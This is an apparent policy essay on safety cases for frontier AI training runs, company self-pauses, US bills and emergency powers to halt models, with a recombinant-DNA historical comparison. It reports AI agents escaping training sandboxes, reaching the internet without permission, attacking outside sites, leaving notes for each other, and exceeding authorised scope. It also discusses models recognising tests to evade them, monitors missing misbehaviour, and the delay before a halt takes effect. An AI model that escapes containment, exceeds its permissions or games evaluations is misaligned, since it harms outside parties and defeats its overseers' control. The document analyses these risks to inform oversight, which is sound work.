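1. **The claim.** "This run is safe" is too vague to check. A better claim is that no agent will reach a computer outside the training cluster. The developer would need separate claims for other dangers, such as theft of the weights.
2. **The setting.** The developer states which model it will train, what tools the agents will have, how many will run at once and what they can connect to. If it later adds a shared service, it has to revise the case.
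3. **The evidence.** The developer lists the ways the claim could be false and shows why each is unlikely. It might have engineers inspect the network settings, and have its strongest existing model try to escape.
4. **The remaining doubts.** The strongest existing model may be weaker than the one in training will be by day 100. The monitors may also miss kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
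5. **The conditions for stopping.** The developer decides in advance that it will halt the run if, for example, any agent contacts an outside address. It also decides who will halt it and what they must learn before restarting.

The third part is hard to show because a long run gives agents many chances to escape. If an agent fails to escape in 300 independent attempts, the true success rate could still be about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 100,000 similar attempts in a run would lead to about 1,000 escapes. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 23,500, the figure from Anthropic's review, a developer would need about 70,500 runs without an escape. Testing alone will rarely be enough, so the developer also has to explain why the barriers should hold.

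A claim about a model's behaviour is harder to support than a claim about a network. For its assessment at OpenAI, Apollo Research split the question of whether a model might secretly work against its developer into four claims, quoted by Mowshowitz: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, the model has not attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claims support one another to some extent. For instance, if the monitors can't detect such reasoning, a clean record from internal use is much weaker evidence.

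A safety case can also become paperwork that supports a conclusion already reached. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger, but the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe. An AI developer that has reserved thousands of chips for next Monday is under similar pressure to assume that its plans are safe.

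### OpenAI's proposal of September 2026

In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed making this a general practice. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it said that "structured safety documentation should be required" before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

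Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) gives the fullest account of OpenAI's guidelines in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"), on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. A team that wants to train a model writes a safety case covering alignment, containment and monitoring. Another employee then looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, and the team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the team's claims. The run pauses automatically if staff do not respond to a priority alert in time. After a serious incident, the company publishes its findings.

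The written dissent is a sensible defence against the Nimrod problem if its author can be blunt about a colleague's project without suffering for it. OpenAI also proposes to hold the leaders of a run accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release. OpenAI went further in November, when it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must now pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. The company says these requirements slow its releases.

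IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* ("OpenAI reveals a close call with an out-of-control model") reports that OpenAI also has a new control system that can halt a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an order. Deciding to give the order takes longer. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff then had 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. An agent could therefore keep running for about an hour.

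In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz wrote that he thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He would give vetoes to the board and technical staff as well, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management. He also wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That change would be valuable because a blocked attempt provides evidence about the model without harming anyone outside the company.

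The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects more fundamentally that OpenAI assumes its training must happen and then tries to keep incidents down. He thinks a company should train models this way only if it can guarantee that it will not interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses, and that the difficulty of giving such a guarantee is the company's problem. Mowshowitz replies that some expected damage is acceptable as long as it has a limit and the developer pays for it.

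Heelan is right that the burden of proof should fall on the developer, because the owners of the Medicare portal and the German wiki never agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiments. But demanding an absolute guarantee would be the "trial without error" that Wildavsky rejected. A developer could reasonably be required to show that an escape is very unlikely and that any likely damage is small enough for the developer to repair.

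The larger weakness is that everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The scheme looks like an approval rule to the company's research staff, but it is weaker for the public than a disclose-and-proceed rule because no law requires OpenAI to publish the safety case or keep the scheme.

OpenAI has since proposed a broader requirement, that all leading developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the proposal on 30 November, as reported in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. They suggested measuring progress towards a threshold with perplexity (how well a model predicts text) and other tests.

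InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence") notes that OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, because they come from the company's private code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains models make by reasoning step by step.

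### Illustration 1: when a delay pays for itself

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that delaying a training run costs $2 billion, and that the developer uses the time to halve the risk of a disaster that would do $500 billion of damage. If *p* is the probability of the disaster without the delay, the delay prevents an expected loss of

*p* × 0.5 × $500 billion = *p* × $250 billion.

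This exceeds $2 billion if *p* is greater than 2/250, or 0.8%. On these figures, a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster justifies the delay.

Of the four inputs, only the cost of the delay is reasonably easy to estimate, and it should include what the public loses by getting a useful model later, as Peltzman's work suggests. Nobody knows the probability or the size of the disaster. It is also hard to say how much risk a delay removes. If it removes a tenth instead of half, the probability of disaster has to exceed 4% to justify the delay. The delay may remove almost no risk if the developer repairs nothing during that time or a rival trains a similar model anyway.

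The result also depends on the disaster being enormous. Suppose the worst likely outcome is an intrusion that does $50 million of damage. Even if it were certain to happen, halving the risk would save only $25 million on average, so a delay costing $2 billion would not be worthwhile. A cheap precaution, such as cutting off internet access, still could be.

### Illustration 2: what a passed test is worth

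Suppose that 1% of new models are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and clears 90% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the test catches 80 and misses 20. Of the 9,900 safe models, 8,910 pass and 990 fail.

A model that passes has about a 0.2% chance of being dangerous (20/8,930), compared with about 7.5% for a model that fails (80/1,070). A failure is a good reason to investigate a model, but it would be a poor reason to ban it permanently, because more than nine in ten of the models that fail are safe.

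In the first illustration, the delay was worth its cost if the chance of disaster was above 0.8%. If every dangerous model led to a $500 billion disaster, a developer should delay after a failed test and proceed after a passed one. If only one dangerous model in ten did so, the chance of disaster after a failed test would be 0.75%, just too low to justify the delay.

The 1% is a guess, because nobody has a count of dangerous frontier models. The 80% is nearly as uncertain. To measure it, testers would need models they knew to be dangerous. They can deliberately train some to misbehave, but these may be easier to catch than a model that became dangerous by accident. The table shows how much the answer depends on both numbers.

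| Change to the example | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 7.5% |
| 0.1% of models are dangerous | 0.02% | 0.8% |
| 10% of models are dangerous | 2.4% | 47% |
| The test catches 40% of dangerous models | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| The test catches 10% of dangerous models | 1% | 1% |
| The test catches no dangerous models | 1.1% | 0% |

The last three rows show what happens if dangerous models detect the test and behave well during it. If the test catches only 10% of them, dangerous and safe models fail equally often, so officials can't use the result to tell them apart. If it catches none, a pass slightly raises the probability that a model is dangerous, because only safe models fail.

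More tests of the same kind may not help, because a model that can recognise the first test can probably recognise the second. In that case, a model that passed both would still have close to a 0.2% chance of being dangerous. If two tests with the original accuracy made their mistakes independently, the chance would be about 0.05%.

OpenAI's guidelines address part of this problem. Developers would track how often a model appears to recognise that it is being tested, and stop the run if the rate exceeds a set level. They would also keep the model's written reasoning away from the automated graders that reward it, so the model has less reason to hide its thinking. Neither measure would catch a model that recognised a test without any visible sign.

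A developer that can't trust a model's good behaviour can still show that the model would have trouble doing harm if it tried. The developer can test the barriers around the model with other models and human attackers, and invite outsiders to inspect the network. If the model is deceptive, this evidence is more reliable than its good behaviour, though a sufficiently capable model might still find a way out that none of the attackers found. Before a training run, this is also the only evidence a developer can have about that particular model, because the model doesn't exist yet.

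## Giving someone the power to stop

A training run can go wrong after its safety case has passed review, so someone must be able to halt it. OpenAI's guidelines give that power to its own senior managers. Congress has not given any official a power designed for this purpose, and the proposals before it differ on who should hold the power and how much that person must know before using it.

### What remains dangerous after each stop

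An order to stop can apply to a training run, internal use, a release, or a service the public already has, but some danger remains in each case.

| What stops | What this prevents | What danger remains |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | The model gaining new abilities, and agents acting during the run | Theft or use of the weights saved so far |
| Internal use | Misuse by most staff, and harm through the company's own files and tools | Theft, and harm during any training or testing that continues |
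| Release | Misuse by customers | Everything that can go wrong inside the company |
| Public access | Further misuse through the company's service | Internal use, theft, and any copies of the weights already published |

The computers in a long training run regularly save the model's weights so a crash doesn't waste the work. If an official halts a 100-day run on day 60, the company still has a model with 60 days of training, which a thief could steal even after all four kinds of stop.

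Deleting the weights would remove that danger, but investigators may need them to find out what went wrong. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require a developer to preserve the weights and activity records after a shutdown order. A sensible order would also require the developer to move them to machines with no outside connection.

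Stopping a model that people rely on can do harm. Under the Kill Switch Act, officials would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, such as power supplies. They would also consider requiring developers to be able to slow a model down, disable one of its abilities, or move users to an earlier version. Developers would have to build the basic shutdown controls before anything went wrong, so this requirement is anticipatory, though the bill's shutdown orders are not.

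### The order against Anthropic in June 2026

The US government has already stopped a frontier model once, using a law written for another purpose. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that evening.

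According to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), the warning reportedly came from Amazon, which had given the government a report on a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and the White House worried that China could gain access to Mythos 5. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports.

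The order took effect within hours, which shows that an official with the legal power to act can do so quickly after a warning. But the warning concerned models that another company could examine. If Anthropic had been using them only internally, Amazon would probably have had nothing to report.

The order also fit the danger poorly. It restricted access by nationality, so it did not bar Anthropic's American staff from using the models, while customers who wanted to find and repair software flaws lost access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity industry. Amodei reportedly agreed that governments should be able to restrict dangerous technologies, but The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026) notes that he considered this concern vague and based on a misunderstanding.

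### Who would decide, and on what finding

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to replace such improvised orders. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, internal use or deployment of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". As in California's law, the potential harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

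The Secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. He would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if the danger was too imminent to wait. A final order would require a written finding stating its factual basis.

The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing inside the department, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. Courts could hear only constitutional claims against the order until it became final. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, so a developer could lose a month and a half of work before it could bring an ordinary appeal to a judge.

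The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes danger from a developer's "storage" of a model, but its emergency power covers only development, deployment and internal use. The Secretary could forbid a company's staff to use a poorly guarded model until the company improved its security. If the company stopped using the model but kept it stored, he might have no emergency power over the weights, even though they could still be stolen.

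Anthropic would give the decision to a judge. It confirmed in October that it was showing lawmakers a draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's controls. Under the draft, no other federal agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

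The draft appears narrower than Anthropic's June policy framework. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Urges Governments to Secure Power to Halt Dangerous AI*, the framework would have let governments block models over a fourth kind of risk, automated AI research, which published accounts of the draft do not list. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

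The Kill Switch Act would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is more restrictive in one way, because the Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" *has occurred*. But the incident need not have hurt anyone, and it is enough that a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from a monitor, or pursued a goal its developer did not intend.

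The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would restrict AI development without first requiring an incident or an emergency finding. According to Sanders's office, it would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process in place.

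People would immediately argue over the first half of that definition. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president said its new model, Astra, might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If it does, the ban could cover a product already on its way to customers. A developer that wanted to avoid the ban would have a reason to describe its model more modestly.

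The European Commission already has some power to stop a model. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a provider that does not comply. It can also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Such a measure might affect a training run, but only if the Act covers the model.

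| Design | Finding | Who decides | What it reaches | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Development, internal use and deployment | On delivery of the order, without notice if urgent | Hearing in the department; court after a final order |
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk of a similar size, from three causes | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Release and use | After Commerce files and the judge rules | Presumably a higher court |
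| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident has occurred outside testing | Secretary of Homeland Security | Running a model and giving people access to it | No waiting period | Request to the Secretary within 48 hours, answered within five days; appeals court within 60 days |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The system meets the definition; none for the pause | Congress, then a new regulator | Development and deployment | Before any incident | Presumably the ordinary courts |
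| EU AI Act | Necessary and appropriate; some measures need a substantiated concern | European Commission | Models on the market, perhaps some in internal use | Probably slow if officials must evaluate the model first | EU courts |

An order also needs a penalty that makes a company obey it. Under the FRONTIER Act, violating an emergency order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. The Kill Switch Act has a fine of up to $20 million a day but no prison term. In the earlier invented example, a delay cost the developer $2 billion. If officials counted one violation a day, ignoring an order for 45 days would cost at most $450 million in fines under the first bill and $900 million under the second. A company could therefore save money by paying the fine, so the threat of prison and the government's right to seek a court injunction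 matter more.

### How close an "imminent" risk has to be

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Under this definition, a risk can be imminent long before the disaster is about to happen, which is not how people ordinarily use the word. The corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse was a present risk for as long as it was weak, even though it might have held for another year.

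On this reading, the Secretary could halt any model that currently posed a foreseeable and material risk of catastrophe. That would let him act early, but it would also make the word "imminent" nearly meaningless. Judges usually try to give every word in a statute some effect, so a company would argue that the disaster itself must be close.

Under the company's reading, the Secretary would have to wait until an attack was close, which could leave him very little time to receive the warning, understand it and issue the order. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, lasted three days.

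A better test of whether harm is "imminent" would be whether it could happen before a slower procedure could prevent it. Officials have time for an ordinary audit if a faulty model will stay disconnected from the internet for six months, but not if it can go online today. To apply this test, they wouldn't need to predict the day on which the model might attack something.

The size of the harm is a separate difficulty. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Officials could still act on a *risk* of such harm, but they would have to base their case on intrusions that did far less damage.

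### The Hugging Face attack under each design

Suppose each proposal had been law in May 2026, when one of OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission.

The FRONTIER Act would have had the best chance of alerting an official. It requires developers to report losing control of a model, even if nobody is hurt, within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it has happened. An OpenAI team saw some of the agents' activity in late May. If the team's knowledge had counted as the company's, OpenAI would have had to report by about 3 June, more than five weeks before the attack. But OpenAI could have argued that one agent on the internet was a network fault rather than a loss of control.

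Even with a prompt report, the Secretary would have had trouble justifying a stop. He would have known that an agent had reached the internet and perhaps that agents were leaving notes for one another, but neither fact shows a risk of a billion-dollar disaster. More usefully, the bill would let an official require a very large developer to undergo a special outside assessment after such an incident. An assessor who spent June reading the agents' messages might have found the problem while it was still small.

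No official could have issued an emergency order during the attack, because such an order must name the developer and the model. Hugging Face knew that somebody had broken in, but not whose agents were responsible. OpenAI identified whose agents they were on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By then, an order could only have prevented another attack.

Anthropic's design would probably have taken effect later, if at all. Judges can grant emergency orders quickly, so going to court would not necessarily have caused much delay. Getting a warning would have been harder. In Anthropic's June framework, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If the draft kept that definition, the events of May would not have been reportable on that ground. Outside evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours,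 but only after completing an assessment.

The Kill Switch Act might not have covered the July attack. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a hacking test, so OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion applied. Officials could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and that the environment was no longer controlled, but the bill does not define "other structured testing".

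The agent that reached the internet in May was still in training, so the exclusion might not have applied to it. Its behaviour could have counted as pursuing an unintended goal, and no one would have had to show that a catastrophe was near. OpenAI would have had 15 days to report, or until about 15 June if it found out at the end of May. This bill could therefore have authorised a stop nearly four weeks before the attack, when the bills that require an imminent catastrophe probably could not have.

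But OpenAI never planned to release the main model. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that make "such technology" available to third parties, and a lawyer could argue that an internal-only model is not such technology. The bill's sponsors could fix this by covering every frontier model a qualifying company runs, whether or not the company releases it.

If the Sanders-Casar pause had covered the training run, it would have prevented the attack even if nobody had noticed a warning. It would also have stopped every harmless run it covered. The European Commission could not have done anything in time because its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

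Under most of these designs, officials would have lacked either the warning or the finding they needed to act. A law could require a less serious finding for a less burdensome order. Officials might be able to disconnect a training run from outside networks for ten days by showing only that an agent had escaped its restrictions, but would have to show a risk of catastrophe to suspend the run for months. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary impose partial restrictions but requires the same finding of catastrophic risk for all of them. The Kill Switch Act comes closer to this graduated approach because it calls for action proportionate to the incident.

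### Developers that stopped themselves

The developers stopped some of their own work in 2026 without being ordered to. *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI's account of preparing the model, describes how the company paused reinforcement learning aimed at products for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

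OpenAI went further after the incident of 20 September, saying it was pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use for its "most capable models", according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press links the pause to earlier incidents involving US government websites and reports that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

Soon afterwards, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters relayed that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the best example of a voluntary stop, because the company acted on a test result before any customer could use the model. Stopping at release is still a limited measure, because the weights already existed and shelving a product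 does not by itself prevent staff from using the model.

These decisions are evidence against the claim that a frontier developer cannot realistically stop, but they are weaker evidence that developers will stop when they should. The company paused training after things had gone wrong, and it decided how long each pause lasted and when the problem was fixed. The public also hears only about the stops that managers disclose, and outsiders don't know how often managers considered stopping but carried on.

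A promise made in advance is supposed to help with this by committing managers before they face the losses from stopping. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026 (*The end of voluntary pauses*, in the newsletter Transformer, February 2026; *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Semafor, February 2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

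The argument for the change is reasonable, because the public may be worse off if a cautious company stops and a careless one overtakes it. But the exception applies during a race at the frontier, when leads are smallest, the temptation to skip precautions is strongest, and the pledge would matter most. Anthropic's pauses that summer show that it will still stop some work without a pledge, but they were partial and lasted weeks. Halting development while rivals catch up would be much harder.

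### Officials who abuse the power or refuse to use it

Anthropic's experience in 2026 also shows why a developer would want a judge involved. The Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February, and Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging unlawful retaliation. According to MeriTalk, a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction, while an appeals panel in Washington declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's models came in June, during this dispute. Neither a company in that position nor the public could easily tell whether the order was a punishment, and the timing does not prove that it was.

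The order's legal basis was also uncertain. *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes it as an unprecedented use of export-control law, which governs transfers of sensitive technology, to restrict the mere use of a model. An official who applies an old law in a new way may lose in court when a stop is most needed.

The FRONTIER Act would reduce this danger by requiring reasons for each order and notice to Congress within three days. Its weakest point is the 45 days without ordinary court review. Congress could let the Secretary act just as quickly and still have a judge review the evidence within a week, while the order stays in force. Anthropic's draft protects developers better at the start, but the government would have to persuade two decision-makers. Because Anthropic would be subject to the rules it drafted, the draft's high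 thresholds deserve close examination.

The opposite failure gets less attention. Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, a stop depends on the Commerce Department choosing to act. Independent assessors could refer a danger to the Secretary but could not make him act. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the President, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act itself, so if the Secretary refused, no other official could use that ground.

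An export-control order might avoid this restriction if officials gave a different reason for it, such as keeping a model from foreign intelligence services. The bill might therefore do less to limit another order like June's than its exclusive wording suggests.

### The dispute over slowing down

A stop lasting a few weeks is much less controversial than slowing the whole industry, which Amodei argued for on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. CNA reports that he feared AI agents working together could seize the whole internet in six months to a year. He proposed embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Of these, Anthropic committed itself only to embedded evaluators.

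Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Their agreement carries some weight because their companies would lose revenue in a slowdown. But a leader can support a joint slowdown while refusing to go first, and a private agreement between competitors to limit their products might break competition law. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety concerns.

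President Trump rejected the idea on 14 September. He called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. One possible answer is that the leading companies expect the rules to hurt smaller rivals more than themselves, which is a reason to check who would bear the cost of a particular rule. But the evidence from the summer's intrusions would be the same whatever Amodei's motives were.

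The most serious objection is that American developers would lose ground to China. The loss would depend on how long the stop lasted. At the four-month doubling time for task length used earlier, a company that makes no progress for *n* months falls a factor of 2^(*n*/4) behind a rival that keeps going.

| Stop | How much longer the rival's tasks become |
|---|---|
| Two weeks, like OpenAI's first pause | About 8% |
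| 45 days, the longest provisional order | About 30% |
| 135 days, a provisional order and one 90-day final order | Slightly more than double |
| One year | Eightfold |

These figures overstate the loss if the developer continues other research during the stop, and understate it if AI systems increasingly speed up their own development. Still, they suggest that the objection is weak against a brief emergency order and strong against a long pause that only one country observes. Sanders and Casar accept part of this point. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, their bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

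Competition with China can also be a reason to stop. Fear of Chinese access to Mythos 5 reportedly contributed to the June 2026 order. If a company's security is so poor that a foreign government can steal its next model, finishing the model quickly would help that government.

On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). The channel could help one government warn the other about an escaped model. It does not commit either government to slow down, and neither could trust the other to pause without a way to check.

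Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, plans a bill to address that problem by letting American laboratories and universities develop tests and verification methods with Chinese counterparts.

### The bills in December 2026

None of these American proposals is law.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was introduced on 23 July and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could reach the House floor in December. By 18 November the act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte,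 who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would expand incident reporting, require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, and override fewer state laws.

Lieu's Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, dates from the same day in July. He wanted Congress to pass it before the end of 2026 and now plans to push for it in the next Congress. Sanders and Casar introduced their ban in both houses in September. Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, reportedly plans another bill, which would prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards exist. Anthropic's proposal was still a private draft in early November.

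Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them if everyone voted.

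## Keeping early rules correctable

A law that takes this many votes to pass will also be hard to amend, and any rule written before there is much evidence will contain mistakes. Lawmakers can apply trial and error to the rules themselves, but they have to plan for it when drafting them.

### Collingridge's remedy

In *The Social Control of Technology*, Collingridge assumed that people would have to make decisions about technology in ignorance, so he asked how much they would lose by being wrong. He preferred decisions whose errors show early, do little damage in the meantime and are cheap to correct. Nuclear power stations do badly by this standard, because people spend years and a great deal of money building one before they can learn that it was a mistake.

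The same standard works for rules. Suppose a mistaken rule does harm worth *h* a month, officials need *n* months to notice and *r* months to change it, and the change itself costs *s*. The mistake then costs

*h* × (*n* + *r*) + *s*.

To take invented figures, a badly designed reporting duty might waste $2 million a month. If officials take six months to notice and six more to fix it, the mistake costs $24 million, plus the cost of the change. A badly designed licensing law might waste $50 million a month. Officials could take two years to notice, because the loss consists of products that nobody built, and Congress could take three more to amend the law, bringing the total to $3 billion.

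The formula assumes that harm builds up steadily, but this is often untrue when a rule is too loose, because all the harm can happen in a single month. A loose rule may also permit something that can't be undone, such as publishing a model's weights. Officials can lift a temporary ban on publishing at any time, so the reversible choice is sometimes the stricter one.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

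Biologists have already loosened an early safety rule step by step as evidence came in. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Morone and Woodhouse recount that his colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might infect a laboratory worker and the viral genes might cause cancer. Berg cancelled the experiment.

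Other scientists were soon planning similar work with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences published a letter about the risks in *Science* and *Nature*. The committee asked researchers to postpone the most worrying experiments, asked NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting of scientists to discuss the risks. Researchers observed the pause, although no law required it.

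At the four-day meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, California, the participants agreed to continue the pause on the riskiest experiments and to allow the rest under safety rules. NIH turned these rules into formal guidelines in June 1976.

The guidelines banned six kinds of experiment, including giving drug resistance to organisms that cause disease, releasing altered organisms into the environment, and growing more than ten litres of them at once. NIH could make exceptions if a researcher showed that the precautions were good enough. The guidelines sorted all other experiments by potential danger and required more containment for the more dangerous ones.

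Containment came in two forms. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, which had air locks, showers and equipment to decontaminate the air. Biological containment meant using bacteria so weak that they would probably die if they escaped. Most researchers used *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain of a common gut bacterium, and the riskier experiments needed a strain that scientists had weakened further.

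The public argument began just as the scientists were reaching agreement. In the summer of 1976, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, warned that Harvard's researchers might create an incurable disease or "even a monster". Members of Congress proposed sixteen bills in 1977. The leading Senate bill, from Edward Kennedy, would have created a national commission to license and inspect laboratories. None of the bills reached the floor, so the rules stayed with NIH.

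### Testing the feared hazards

Much of the research that followed examined whether an altered organism could escape and survive, whether it could pass its new DNA to other organisms, and whether that DNA would make it dangerous.

Researchers tested K-12's survival by having volunteers swallow up to ten billion of the bacteria, all of which died within a few days. Over two years, they took samples from 64 people who worked with K-12 using only ordinary precautions, and never found the strain. Experts who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the strain does not settle in the human gut, although they noted that antibiotics or starvation might change this.

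An epidemic also seemed unlikely. Of almost 4,000 infections caught in laboratories, only two involved any type of *E. coli*, and neither patient had infected anyone else.

For the third question, NIH paid for an experiment in which scientists tried to create a dangerous organism. They put a virus's DNA into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. Only one of thirteen combinations made the mice ill, and it did so much less often than the virus alone would have. Most scientists found the result reassuring, but critics pointed out that even that one combination was a new route of infection. In a similar study, hamsters developed tumours only when researchers inserted two copies of the virus at once, which could conceivably happen by accident.

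NIH loosened the guidelines in 1978, 1980, 1981 and 1982. It first reduced the biological containment for K-12 experiments to the lowest level, then exempted most of them. By the spring of 1982 it no longer banned any category of experiment. It considered abolishing the guidelines that year but kept them.

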